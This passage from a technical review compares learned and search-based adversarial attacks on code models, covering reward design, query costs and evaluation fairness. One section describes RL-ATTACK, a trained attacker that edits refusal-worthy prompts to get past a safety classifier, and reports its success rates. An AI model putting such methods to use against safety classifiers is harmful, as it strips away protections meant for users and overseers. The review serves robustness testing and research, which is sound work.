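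Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply multi-objective search to code in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*. Their attack, MOAA, renames identifiers using suggestions from CodeT5. It minimises the target model's confidence in the correct answer, the difference in meaning between old and new names, and the share of tokens changed. Zhou and colleagues argue that quality requirements are subjective and can conflict with the aim of fooling the model. Their results support the claim about conflict, since examples that lowered the model's confidence more also tended to change more tokens.

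Even with the two added quality objectives, MOAA had a higher success rate than ALERT in seven of nine tests on classification tasks. For vulnerability detection, MOAA's success rate was 52.6% against CodeBERT, compared with 51.6% for ALERT, and 92.7% against GraphCodeBERT, compared with 70.5%. Some of the gain comes from the names CodeT5 suggests, because MOAA did worse when it used ALERT's suggestions instead.

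It is harder to tell whether the quality objectives improved the code. In the CodeBERT vulnerability test, MOAA's examples changed 10.3% of tokens on average and ALERT's changed 9.7%. MOAA's new names were also further in meaning from the originals. Zhou and colleagues explain that MOAA's averages cover its whole set of solutions, including extreme ones that do a lot of damage but have lower quality. When they took the best value in each set for each measure, MOAA did better than the other attacks. But the best values for different measures may come from different examples, so this doesn't show that any one example was better overall.

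The tester still has to pick an example from the set, which again requires weights. Yin and colleagues compared MIST, another multi-objective search, with MOAA, ALERT and CODA, using a combined score for success rate, number of queries and three measures of change. MIST came first when all five measures had equal weight, and in most cases when success rate had 60% of the weight. On Java programs, with a detector called GPTSniffer as the target model, MOAA succeeded 59.9% of the time and MIST 48.4%, but MIST's examples differed from the originals by an average of 93 characters, compared with 145 for MOAA.

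Postponing the choice takes more computation with a learned attack. A search can keep 30 candidates with different trade-offs while it attacks one program. A policy trained on a weighted sum learns only the trade-off set by one value of α, so comparing five values requires training five policies.

### RL-ATTACK's comparison of rewards

RL-ATTACK contains the most extensive comparison of rewards for a trained attacker, though it concerns ordinary language, not code. Chen and colleagues used a weighted sum of two terms, Q and E. Q is the similarity in meaning between the original and edited texts. They tried three formulas for E, based on the target model's confidence in the correct label before the attack, C, and after it, C′.

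| Variant | Formula for E | Confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | Confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C − C′ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | sigmoid(C − C′) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | C × (C − C′) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |

Variant A is the plain drop in the model's confidence. Variant B converts the drop into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to limit the influence of extreme values. Variant C gives a larger reward for the same drop when the model started out confident, since those cases should be the hardest.

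Under variant B, an edit with no effect receives a reward of 0.5, and even one that makes the model more confident in the correct answer receives at least 0.27. Because RL-ATTACK subtracts no baseline, training reinforces these edits too. Variant B also shrinks the differences in reward between edits. A 0.4 drop in confidence raises the reward by 0.4 under variant A but by only about 0.1 under variant B, so the same α gives text similarity roughly four times as much influence under variant B.

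None of the variants includes a bonus for changing the model's answer. With two possible labels, lowering the model's confidence in the correct label from 0.99 to 0.60 earns 0.39 under variant A, even though the answer stays correct. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 makes the attack succeed but earns only 0.10. Most of CloneGen's reward, by contrast, depends on success.

Chen and colleagues combined the three variants with eleven values of α, from 0 to 1, and three limits on the number of tokens the attack could change. They tested the resulting 99 configurations on prompts that a language model should refuse. After the attack, a safety classifier still judged 64 to 80% of responses safe, depending on the configuration, with an average of 71%. No variant, value of α or token limit was consistently better than the others.

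One of the weights was α = 0, which rewards the attacker only for keeping the text similar, not for succeeding. If even that setting didn't stand out as worse, the test may not have been sensitive enough to separate good rewards from bad ones. It used only 50 prompts, so each result has a standard error of about six percentage points. The results also predicted performance on other data poorly. Four trained attackers each left 68% of responses safe on these prompts, but between 2% and 22% on the evaluation set.

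Chen and colleagues chose variant A, mainly for simplicity, with a limit of three tokens and α = 1, which gives the quality term no weight. In the final tests on generative models, the edited prompts still had average similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99, probably because the attack changed so few tokens. The limit on edits seems to have kept the prompts close to the originals, as the quality term was meant to do.

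These results support starting with a simple reward and a strict limit on edits, and collecting a larger validation set before tuning α. The reward may still matter for code, where changing a single token can stop a program from compiling.

### When a policy exploits the quality score

A quality score measures only part of what a tester means by quality, so training can raise it through changes that make the code worse in other ways. For example, changing `i < n` to `i <= n` barely affects CodeBLEU, so a policy rewarded partly for its CodeBLEU score could keep a high average while introducing bugs. A policy could also exploit a language-model judge's preference for longer names.

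Even reasonable measures can rate worse edits higher. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a C function, `set_system_memory_map`, with a parameter named `mr`. ALERT renamed the parameter to `fr`, MOAA renamed it to `memory_map`, and both changes fooled CodeBERT. A score based on edit distance would rate `fr` higher because it changes only one letter each time the name occurs, although `memory_map` fits the function much better.

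Researchers can detect this by keeping at least one measure out of the reward. For example, when Yin and colleagues ran MOAA against GPTSniffer on Python code, its successful examples changed only 7% of identifiers, while ALERT's changed 63%. But MOAA's examples differed from the originals by 281 characters on average, and ALERT's by 45. MOAA's objectives include the share of tokens changed but not the number of characters, so a very long replacement name can be penalised no more than a short one. The two attacks succeeded on different programs, which may explain some of the gap. MIST, which does minimise the number of characters changed, also altered about 7% of identifiers, but its examples differed from the originals by 139 characters on average.

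To check whether a policy is exploiting the quality score in its reward, the tester can save copies of the policy during training and run each one on the same held-out programs. The tester then also scores the results with a measure left out of the reward. If the reward's quality score stays level or rises while the held-out measure gets worse, the policy is probably exploiting the score. The two measures need to have different weaknesses. Embedding similarity is a poor check on CodeBLEU because reversing a comparison barely changes either one, whereas compiling and running the program can reveal the change. For identifier names, human ratings of a sample are a better check.

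An untrained policy that makes the same kinds of edit is a useful control for checking whether an attacker has learned to exploit the classifier used for its reward. In RL-ATTACK, Chen and colleagues trained the attacker using scores from one safety classifier, Llama Guard, then also judged the final responses with OpenAI's Moderation API, which played no part in training. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the trained attacker left 11.5% of responses safe according to Llama Guard and 42% according to the Moderation API, while the untrained attacker left 15.5% and 61.5%. The benefit of training was therefore larger under the Moderation API (19.5 points, compared with 4), which suggests that the gap between the trained attacker's two scores did not come from exploiting Llama Guard. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the benefit shrank from 5.1 points under Llama Guard to 0.4 under the Moderation API, but with standard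 errors of about three to four points, this could be chance.

A held-out measure stops being independent once the tester uses it to choose α or select a saved policy. The final evaluation then needs a measure not used for either choice, such as an execution test or a new set of human ratings.

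## Comparing success, speed and total cost

To compare a learned attack with a search-based one, a tester needs four figures:

- training queries, the calls made to the target model or a surrogate model while the policy learns
- training time, which also includes updating the policy's weights
- attack-time queries for each new program
- attack-time seconds for each new program

Papers often give only the attack-time figures.

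### When training pays for itself

Suppose training takes T queries, a search uses s queries per program and the trained policy uses p. After N programs, the search has used sN queries and the learned attack T + pN. The two totals are equal when

N = T / (s − p)

This is the training cost divided by the saving per program. The same formula works for time. The figures below are invented.

| | Search | Learned attack | Break-even |
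|---|---|---|---|
| Training queries | 0 | 200,000 | |
| Attack-time queries per program | 500 | 1 | 401 programs |
| Training time | 0 | 10 hours | |
| Attack-time seconds per program | 25 | 0.1 | 1,446 programs |

After 400 programs, the search has used 200,000 queries and the learned attack 200,400. After one more program, the learned attack has used fewer in total. It needs many more programs to save time overall, because at 0.05 seconds per query, its 200,000 training queries take less than three of the ten training hours. Running and updating the policy takes the rest. A team that pays for each query would look mainly at the break-even point in queries, while a team testing its own model on its own machines would look mainly at the one in time.

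The result depends heavily on which search the policy replaces. HogVul, the particle-swarm attack, needed about 69 queries per program on Devign. If it replaced a search that efficient, the same policy would have to attack about 2,900 programs to save as many queries as its training used. It would never save any if it used as many queries per program as the search.

The formula also assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. Suppose the search succeeds on 60% of programs and the policy on 40%. To find as many adversarial examples as the policy finds in N programs, the search needs to attack only two thirds as many programs, which takes about 333N queries. The break-even point rises from 401 programs to 602. Even beyond that point, a team with a fixed set of programs finds fewer adversarial examples with the policy than with the search.

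The team could run the policy first and search only where it fails. This would take an average of 1 + 0.6 × 500 = 301 queries per program, 199 fewer than the search alone, and would find at least as many adversarial examples. After 1,006 programs, the queries saved would exceed those used for training. The number of programs needed is probably higher, since programs on which the policy fails are likely to be harder for the search too.

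### What CARL's results leave out

CARL, the one-step policy built on CodeBERT, achieved higher success rates on summarisation, translation and repair while maintaining code quality, according to the review by Chen and colleagues. The review gives no success rates, query counts or times for CARL, and does not state whether the comparison included its training. The reported result therefore doesn't show whether CARL uses fewer resources overall than a search, or how many programs it would have to attack before it did. Of the learned attacks on code models, CARL is the one for which that number would be most useful to know.

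Query counts for search-based attacks on one of the same tasks give a rough idea of how many queries CARL could save. In one set of tests on summaries by CodeT5, *CodeAttack* used 315 queries per program and succeeded on 82.8%. BERT-Attack used 1,014 and succeeded on 78.4%, while TextFooler, another attack designed for English, used 410 and succeeded on 64.6%. If a policy took the hypothetical 200,000 queries to train and then one query per program, its total would match CodeAttack's after about 640 programs and BERT-Attack's after about 200. A learned attack can therefore look efficient just because it is compared with an inefficient search, so the fair comparison is with the search that the team would otherwise use.

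### CloneGen's head-to-head test

Zhang and colleagues compared CloneGen's trained agent with three other ways of choosing edits, all using the same fifteen transformations. Each method produced an edited version of each of the 52,000 programs in the dataset. They then tested three clone detectors on 52,000 pairs that were clones and 52,000 that were not.

The detectors' scores are F1 values, which combine precision (the share of reported clones that are real) and recall (the share of real clones that the detector finds). A lower F1 means a more damaging attack.

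| Method | TextLSTM | ASTNN | TBCCD | Hours for 52,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited programs | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.990 | |
| Random search | 0.882 | 0.701 | 0.891 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.877 | 0.676 | 0.908 | 20.70 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.666 | 0.592 | **0.739** | 4.33 |
| Trained agent | **0.502** | **0.530** | 0.863 | 168 |

The agent did the most damage to TextLSTM and ASTNN, but the genetic algorithm did much more damage to TBCCD. The agent took 39 times as long as the genetic algorithm, at about 11.6 seconds per program compared with 0.3.

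Zhang and colleagues call these hours "code generation time" and don't say whether they include training. They attribute the agent's slowness to its encoder, its calls to a detector and its making only one edit at a time, all of which also apply after training. If the 168 hours exclude training, the agent takes longer than the genetic algorithm on every program and can never make up its training time. If they include it, we don't know how long the trained agent takes on a new program. The number of detector queries is also missing, so nobody can calculate how many programs the agent would have to attack before it used fewer queries in total than the genetic algorithm.

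The test is uneven because only the agent received feedback from a detector while choosing its edits. Random search switches each possible edit on or off with equal probability and produces one version. The genetic algorithm searches for the version whose text differs most from the original, and the Markov chain method searches for code to which a simple statistical model assigns low probability. The agent's lead could therefore come from the feedback, from learning, or from both.

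The feedback came from TextLSTM, which was also one of the three detectors in the final test. The agent's F1 was 0.164 lower than the genetic algorithm's on TextLSTM and 0.062 lower on ASTNN, but 0.124 higher on TBCCD. This suggests that much of what the agent learned was specific to TextLSTM.

A better test would give the other methods the same feedback. In 168 hours, random search could produce about 190 versions of every program, or fewer once checking time is included, and keep any that fooled TextLSTM. A genetic algorithm could use TextLSTM's confidence instead of text difference. If the agent still did better, that would be evidence that training helps.

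Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline that applied three kinds of edit wherever possible, without search or training: inserting junk code, rewriting constants, and deleting comments and debugging output. These edits lowered F1 to 0.691 on TextLSTM, 0.675 on ASTNN and 0.860 on TBCCD. On TBCCD, they lowered F1 as much as the trained agent did. Simple edits like these are worth trying before a week of training.

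The F1 scores for TextLSTM and ASTNN look like averages over the two classes, clones and non-clones, while those for TBCCD follow the stated formula. For the agent's attack on TextLSTM, for example, the formula gives an F1 of 0.581 from the published precision of 0.607 and recall of 0.558, but the published F1 is 0.502, and the text gives 0.421 at one point. The inconsistency doesn't affect the ranking of attacks on any one detector, but it makes the detectors harder to compare.

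The headline claim that 44.2% of CloneGen's clone pairs evaded TextLSTM, 40.1% evaded ASTNN and 32.9% evaded TBCCD also depends on how recall was calculated, because each figure is one minus recall. If recall is an average over both classes, the first two figures are error rates for all pairs, including non-clones. ASTNN's scores fit a detector that correctly classified 98% of one class and only 22% of the other, so the share of clones that evaded it could be far from 40.1%. The 32.9% for TBCCD comes from the genetic algorithm, while the agent's figure was 12.9%.

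### A trained attacker and its untrained copy

Chen and colleagues ran their RL-ATTACK with and without training, a control that CloneGen lacks. The untrained version uses BERT's ordinary suggestions for replacement words, so any difference in results should come from what the attacker learned.

The main tests attacked BERT classifiers on SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs for which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. MNLI has a "matched" test set, with the same kinds of text as its training data, and a "mismatched" one. The table gives the share of answers still correct after the attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. Lower is better for the attacker for both numbers.

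| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK, trained | 2.03% (13) | 0.90% (15) | 0.80% (16) |
| RL-ATTACK, untrained | 5.73% (18) | 3.00% (14) | 2.10% (32) |
| BERT-Attack | 5.73% (16) | 7.90% (19) | 7.00% (24) |
| TextFooler | 4.00% (60) | 9.60% (78) | 8.30% (86) |

Without training, RL-ATTACK left only 2 to 6% of answers correct across the three test sets, so most of its strength here comes from its search and from BERT's language modelling. Training eliminated 62 to 70% of the remaining correct answers on each test set, and the trained attacker changed a slightly smaller share of the text.

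Training saved only five queries per example on SNLI and 16 on the mismatched set, and it added one on the matched set. Chen and colleagues' counts exclude training queries, which they argue matter little because they train offline against models that are inexpensive to run. This is reasonable for a tester who owns the target model, but at five queries saved per example, it would take 4,000 examples to offset even 20,000 training queries. The higher success rate is a better reason to train on these tasks.

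Chen and colleagues also list four attacks that see only the target's final label and used 1,000 queries each. On SNLI they left 1.30% of answers correct, fewer than RL-ATTACK did, but they left more correct on the other two datasets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because RL-ATTACK sees the target's confidence.

Results on generative models were weaker. In five of the six combinations of target model and safety judge, training lowered the share of safe responses by only 0.4 to 5.1 percentage points, with standard errors of 2.6 to 3.8 points for the trained attacker. In the sixth, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged by the Moderation API, training lowered the share by 19.5 points. This was also the only combination in which training saved more than two queries per prompt.

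For these tests, Chen and colleagues reported a full training set of 16,776 prompts. The attacker trained once on each, so it needed at least that many scores from Llama Guard, the safety classifier that stood in for the more expensive target models. Training queries to a surrogate are cheaper, but a tester should still count them separately from calls to the target.

Tuning can require far more scores than the final training run. If Chen and colleagues trained each of their 99 configurations on the full set, they needed at least 1.66 million scores. The benefit of training varied widely among the six configurations they examined in detail. In one, training reduced the share of safe responses from 16% to 15%, and in another from 18% to 2%. A tester who tries many settings and reports only the best should count the scores used for all of them.

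### Learned attacks on images

Evidence from image classifiers is useful because researchers have compared trained attackers with strong searches on unseen inputs. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train agents that change a few features of an image at each step. They trained each agent for 1,200 policy updates with three random seeds, then tested it on unseen images.

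One agent, RL Max Loss, must keep its total change to an image within a fixed limit. The table compares it with Square Attack, a random search with the same limit, on small images from CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) and SVHN (house numbers). Each entry gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Target model and images | RL Max Loss | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
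| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 59%, 315 | 53%, 335 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64%, 259 | 61%, 350 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 28%, 332 | 31%, 344 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 45%, 285 | 48%, 263 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 60%, 255 | 48%, 273 |
| ViT-B/16, SVHN | 32%, 344 | 29%, 262 |

The agent succeeded more often than Square Attack in four of the six settings, with an average success rate of 48% compared with 45%. It did about as well on unseen images as on its training images, so it had learned more than how to attack particular images. Its average success rate against each target model rose by 8.7 to 13.2% between the start and end of training.

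The headline result, 17% more success with 31% fewer queries, is much larger. It comes from a different agent, RL Min Norm, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change and is instead rewarded partly for keeping it small. On VGG-16 and SVHN, it succeeded on 65% of images, but its average change was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack. In the same setting, the agent with a fixed limit gained 12 points and used 7% fewer queries. Some of the headline gain therefore probably comes from larger changes to the image.

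Domico and colleagues don't report how many queries the 1,200 updates took. If each update used 1,000, an invented figure, training would take 1.2 million queries. The largest saving in the table is 91 queries per image, for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. At that rate, the agent would have to attack about 13,200 images to save as many queries as training used. In two of the settings, the agent used more queries than Square Attack, so it would never make up for the training queries.

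### Setting up a fair comparison

A comparison of learned and search-based attacks on code should give both the same programs, the same allowed edits and the same kind of feedback. For example, a policy trained with class scores shouldn't be compared with a search that receives only labels. The policy's training set should also exclude the test programs. CloneGen's test allowed both kinds of attack the same edits but gave them different kinds of feedback.

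The attacks should have equal query budgets, which can reasonably be set in two ways. Giving each attack the same number of queries per program shows which is better once training is over, while giving each the same total, including training, shows which is more efficient for a particular job. With the invented figures, the search could attack 300 programs on a total budget of 150,000 queries, while the policy would still be in training. With 250,000 queries, the search could attack 500 programs and the policy up to 50,000. The tester should base the total on how many programs the team has.

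Average query counts can mislead even when budgets are equal, because many papers average only over successes. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 easy programs with 20 queries each and fails on everything else. Attack B succeeds on the same 50 with 15 queries each, and on 30 hard ones with 300 each. B is better on every program, but its average is 122 queries and A's is 20.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) notes that a stronger image attack can raise its average query count by solving difficult images just before the query limit. It therefore also compares attacks on the images that the weakest baseline could solve. On the shared programs in the example, B averages 15 queries and A averages 20.

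Yang and colleagues tried to capture success and cost in one number for HogVul. Their measure, attack success rate per query, is

APQ = success rate in % / average queries per attack

HogVul had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of dataset and target model, but the highest APQ in only six. In the other three, a less successful attack had the highest APQ.

An attack can raise a ratio like this by giving up early. For example, an attack on 100 programs might solve 60 of them in 20 queries each and another 30 in 200 each, and spend its limit of 500 on each of the other ten without solving them. Its success rate is 90%, its average is 122 queries per program and its APQ is 0.74. If the tester lowers the limit to 20 queries, the success rate falls by a third to 60%, but the APQ roughly quadruples to 3.

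APQ is even less suitable for learned attacks because it ignores training. The invented policy, with 40% success at one query each, would score 40, and the search, with 60% success at 500 queries, would score 0.12. The policy's score would be the same whether training took two hundred queries or two hundred million. The formula is also somewhat unclear, since Yang and colleagues divide by the queries per successful attack in their text but by the queries per attack in their equation.

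Yang and colleagues' test with fixed total budgets is easier to interpret. With 30,000 queries on Devign, HogVul found about 384 adversarial examples, compared with about 95 for DIP, which inserts dead code, and about 50 for ALERT. HogVul was also well ahead with 5,000 and 10,000 queries, though ALERT attacked only 21 programs with the 5,000-query budget. The published averages are 124 queries per successful attack for HogVul and 600 for ALERT. HogVul's average doesn't fit its total, because 384 successes at 124 queries each would take about 47,600 queries, well over the 30,000 budget.

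A plot of success against the query limit shows more than any single number, because it gives the share of programs that the attack has solved within each limit. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) uses one to compare its attack, RIBA, with Square Attack on 9,498 images that the target model had classified correctly. Both attacks eventually succeeded on every image, but RIBA had succeeded on more images at every limit shown. RIBA needed 107 queries on average and Square Attack needed 147. The medians were only 50 and 67, so a minority of difficult images accounted for much of the total number of queries.

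For a learned attack, the tester can draw a second plot of adversarial examples found against total queries. The policy's line stays at zero until training ends and then climbs steeply, while the search's line climbs steadily from the start. With the invented success rates of 40% and 60%, the lines cross at about 200,600 queries, where each attack has found roughly 241 adversarial examples.

Finally, the tester should train the policy several times with different random seeds, since two runs with the same settings can produce policies that behave differently. Testing one trained policy on more programs doesn't measure this variation. RL-ATTACK's standard errors, for example, come from dividing the evaluation data into ten parts, so they don't show how much the results would change with a second training run. Searches that make random choices need repeated runs too, and Yang and colleagues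 averaged ten runs for each attack.

The extra training runs count towards the experiment's total queries, but a team that needs only one policy shouldn't normally include them all in its break-even calculation. It should include them all if it trains several policies and keeps the best. With five runs of 200,000 queries each, that raises the break-even point in the first example from 401 programs to 2,005.

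## Letting a search reuse earlier attempts

A greedy search that fails on a function has tested dozens of renamings and made little use of most of the results. Some attacks combine learning with search by using those results to choose what to test next. They differ mainly in how long they keep what they learn. ITGen keeps it while attacking one program, and RNNS only while renaming one variable. Greedy Cayley Graph Search can start with a list of damaging names built from other programs, and the toolkit URET can train a Q-network to rank edits for a search.

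### Predicting the next variant: ITGen

In *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, Huang, Sun and Yan (2025) argue that earlier renaming attacks learn too little from failed attempts. Their attack, ITGen, represents each version of a program as a bit vector, a list of zeros and ones. A simple encoding has one bit for each possible renaming. For `sum_all`, four bits could stand for renaming `values` to `items`, `values` to `queue`, `count` to `size` and `count` to `head`, in that order. The version with `items` and `size` is then 1010.

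ITGen combines these vectors with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the lowest value of a function using few evaluations. In its standard form, the loop has four steps:

1. The attack queries the target model on a few variants and records each bit vector with its score A(x), here the probability of the correct label.
2. It fits a statistical model to the records. For any untested variant, this model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty.
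3. It uses the predictions to pick the most promising untested variant, without querying the target model.
4. It queries the target model on that variant, adds the result to the records and returns to step 2, unless the attack has succeeded or run out of queries.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar variants have similar scores. It measures similarity with a function known as a kernel. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, attack text and protein classifiers with a kernel that learns how much each position in the input matters. A common form is

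k(x, x′) = exp(−Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ)

where dᵢ is 1 if the two variants differ at position i and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ comes from the records. If renaming `total` has barely changed any score so far, its weight falls towards zero. ALERT ranks the variables once, before it tries any names, whereas this kernel can revise its estimates as results come in.

For step 3, a common choice is the variant with the highest expected improvement:

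EI(x) = E[ max(0, A* − A(x)) ]

Here A* is the lowest score so far, and the average is over the statistical model's uncertainty about A(x). Suppose the attack's best score is 0.72. It has tested `items` with many names for `count`, but not with `head`, and it has tested `queue` and `head` only separately. The statistical model predicts 0.81 for `items` with `head`, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.87 for `queue` with `head`, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The first pair has almost no chance of scoring below 0.72, so its expected improvement is practically zero. The second has a worse predicted score, but its much greater uncertainty gives it an expected improvement of 0.0125. The attack therefore tests `queue` with `head`, the pair that greedy search missed, and succeeds. In practice, `queue` would have many untested partners, and the attack might try several before reaching `head`.

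The predictions use no queries, but they take computation. The time needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of records, so fitting ten times as many records takes about a thousand times as long. Lee and colleagues reduce the computation by fitting the process to a sample of the records and by splitting long inputs into blocks.

Huang and colleagues tested ITGen on nine code models and report that it raised the average attack success rate by 47.98% over ALERT and by 69.70% over BeamAttack. When Duan and colleagues ran the three attacks on clone detection, ITGen's relative gains were smaller, about 16% over ALERT and 46% over BeamAttack. A result on one task doesn't refute an average over several, but testers can't count on ITGen to find about 50% more adversarial examples than ALERT.

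The efficiency claim was better supported. ITGen and CODA took the least time and the fewest queries of the five attacks in that comparison. CODA, which can also edit a program's structure, succeeded more often than ITGen.

### Moving through a space of names: RNNS

RNNS, the attack in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, replaces variable names with names from a large collection of real ones. An encoder trained separately from the target model turns each name into a vector. For each variable, the attack runs up to six rounds. In each round, it predicts a point in the vector space where damaging names may lie, called the search seed, and tests the 60 permitted names closest to it.

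Let e(v) be the vector for a name v, c the best name found so far and p the best name before that. The prediction is

Δ = e(c) − e(p)

m ← 0.8m + 0.2Δ

seed = e(c) + m

The vector m is a running average of past movement and starts at zero. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that `values` is at (0, 0) and `items`, at (1, 0), does the most damage in the first round. Then Δ is (1, 0), m is (0.2, 0) and the new seed is (1.2, 0), slightly beyond `items` in the direction that just helped. If `entries`, at (1.5, 1), does the most damage in the next round, m becomes (0.26, 0.2) and the seed moves to (1.76, 1.2).

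RNNS requires each replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the original name and to differ from it in length by fewer than four characters. Because both limits are relative to the original name, the search can't drift far from it, no matter how the seed changes.

The published pseudocode resets m for every variable, so RNNS doesn't carry movement over from one variable to the next or from one program to another. The pseudocode also doesn't remove names that the attack has already tested. If no name improves the score in a variable's first round, the seed stays the same and the next round tests the same 60 names again. An implementation should save the earlier answers or skip to the next variable.

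RNNS compared well with the other attacks available in 2023. The tests covered 18 models, made by training CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on six datasets each. On average, RNNS succeeded on 68% of programs with 734 queries per program, MHM on 53% with 790, and ALERT on 50% with 1,021. But RNNS used the fewest queries against only eight of the models.

The prediction step's contribution is harder to determine because the tests did not include a version with m fixed at zero. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, RNNS succeeded on 69.18% of programs with 588 queries, while a particle swarm using the same collection of names succeeded on 63.63% with 3,945. But in the later benchmark by Wen and colleagues, where every search had the same candidates, RNNS beat greedy search by less than one percentage point. Much of RNNS's original lead over ALERT and MHM therefore probably came from its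 larger supply of names.

Removing the limits on names raised RNNS's success rate on authorship attribution with CodeBERT from 73.39% to 91.74% and cut its queries from 1,030 to 448 per program.

### Scoring edits first and combining them later

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) present Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS) in *XOXO*. The Cayley graph here is a tree of all possible sequences of edits, in which each branch adds one edit. GCGS can use any semantics-preserving edit, but Štorek and colleagues tested it only with renaming.

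The search has two phases. It first samples a set of renamings, tests each one alone and records the target model's confidence in the correct answer. If none succeeds, it returns to the original program and applies the renamings one after another, starting with the one that left the confidence lowest. It skips any that conflict with an earlier choice and queries the target model after each addition. If this also fails, it samples more renamings and repeats both phases, keeping the recorded confidence values.

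With three variables and 30 names for each, testing every renaming alone takes 90 queries, and combining them takes at most three more. Full greedy search can take 180 because it retests the names for the remaining variables after every change. GCGS relies on this retesting being mostly unnecessary.

The assumption is that two edits which each lower the model's confidence will lower it further together:

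A(x with both edits) ≤ min( A(x with edit 1), A(x with edit 2) )

Štorek and colleagues sampled pairs of such edits on two code-generation datasets. On average, confidence was lower after both edits than after the more damaging one alone, with p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assumption is therefore a good guide on average, but it may not hold for every pair. It also doesn't help with `queue` and `head`. GCGS would apply `items` first because it does more damage alone, which rules out `queue`, and would place `head` near the end of the list because it slightly raises the model's confidence.

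A test on HumanEval+, a set of Python programming problems, measured what the combining phase adds. The target model wrote a function after reading three solved problems, and the attack renamed identifiers in those examples. An attack succeeded if the model had solved the problem before the renaming but its new function failed a test. GCGS raised the success rate by 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points across six open models, compared with testing only single renamings. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the rate rose from 43.50% to 50.63%. Most of the successes therefore needed only a single renaming.

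Štorek and colleagues also compared GCGS with four earlier renaming attacks on two classification tasks. Each entry in the table gives the success rate, then the number of queries per program, both averaged over CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+. WIR-Random ranks the variables by importance and gives them random names.

| Attack | Vulnerability detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 67%, 661 | 22%, 2,072 |
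| MHM | 72%, 542 | 32%, 939 |
| WIR-Random | 73%, 135 | 29%, 228 |
| RNNS | 82%, 388 | 45%, 1,016 |
| GCGS | 95%, 222 | 67%, 1,087 |
| GCGS with warm-up | 98%, 120 | 78%, 703 |

GCGS had a higher success rate than all four earlier attacks on every model. This lead doesn't come from the search alone, because each attack used its own set of candidate names. GCGS took its names from the tasks' training data, without the similarity limits that RNNS applies. It changed fewer identifiers than the other attacks and scored higher on CodeBLEU, but neither measure shows whether the new names suit the code. When queries are tightly limited, WIR-Random would still be worth trying, especially on clone detection.

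### Warming up on other programs

The last row of the table gives the results for GCGS when it starts with a list of names that worked on other programs. To build this list, a warm-up stage tries random replacement names on training programs and records how much each one lowers the model's confidence on average. It then checks the best names by running the attack on separate validation programs, and repeats the process until the results stop improving. Štorek and colleagues used 1,000 training and 100 validation programs for vulnerability detection, about 4% of the dataset, and 4,000 and 200 for clone detection. The target models had not trained on any of these programs.

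The comparison between the last two rows is unusually well controlled, since both attacks use the same search and source of names and differ only in the learned list. The next table gives the resources used to build the list and the break-even point in queries, calculated as for a trained policy.

| Task and model | Warm-up queries | Success, without → with | Queries per program, without → with | Break-even |
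|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, CodeBERT | 1.57 million | 93% → 97% | 259 → 167 | 17,000 programs |
| Vulnerability, GraphCodeBERT | 1.42 million | 94% → 97% | 229 → 147 | 17,300 |
| Vulnerability, CodeT5+ | 1.66 million | 98% → 100% | 177 → 46 | 12,700 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 1.18 million | 72% → 81% | 1,032 → 728 | 3,900 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 0.97 million | 64% → 83% | 1,150 → 545 | 1,600 |
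| Clones, CodeT5+ | 1.29 million | 65% → 69% | 1,078 → 835 | 5,300 |

The usual test set of Devign, the vulnerability dataset, has 2,732 functions, far too few for the queries saved to make up for those used in the warm-up. The warm-up is easier to justify on clone detection, where the search without it uses many queries and often fails. Even there, the extra adversarial examples may matter more to a team than the queries saved. The savings are also uncertain. On vulnerability detection with CodeT5+, the average of 46 queries had a standard deviation of 48 over five runs.

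Štorek and colleagues count the warm-up calls as queries to a surrogate model and list them separately for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+, so the surrogate seems to have been the same type of model as the target. This is the easiest case for a learned list. The warm-up took about 14 hours on one GPU, which is practical for a team with its own copy of the model but could be expensive through a paid service.

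Successful attacks on CodeT5+ in vulnerability detection changed an average of only 1.05 identifiers, so one name from the list was usually enough. The detector classified only 62% of unedited functions correctly, which partly explains why its predictions were so easy to change. A team that finds such a weakness can save the most damaging names and try them directly on each new version of the model.

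### A trained network or a simple table: URET

The warm-up list gives a name the same rank whether the function under attack sorts an array or opens a file. A trained network can instead take the current input into account, and *URET* compares the two approaches within the same toolkit.

URET can rank possible edits in four ways. It can order them at random, test each one on the target model, look up each edit's average effect in a table built from training inputs, or use a Q-network to predict each edit's value from the current input. A beam search then applies the highest-ranked edits and keeps the best results.

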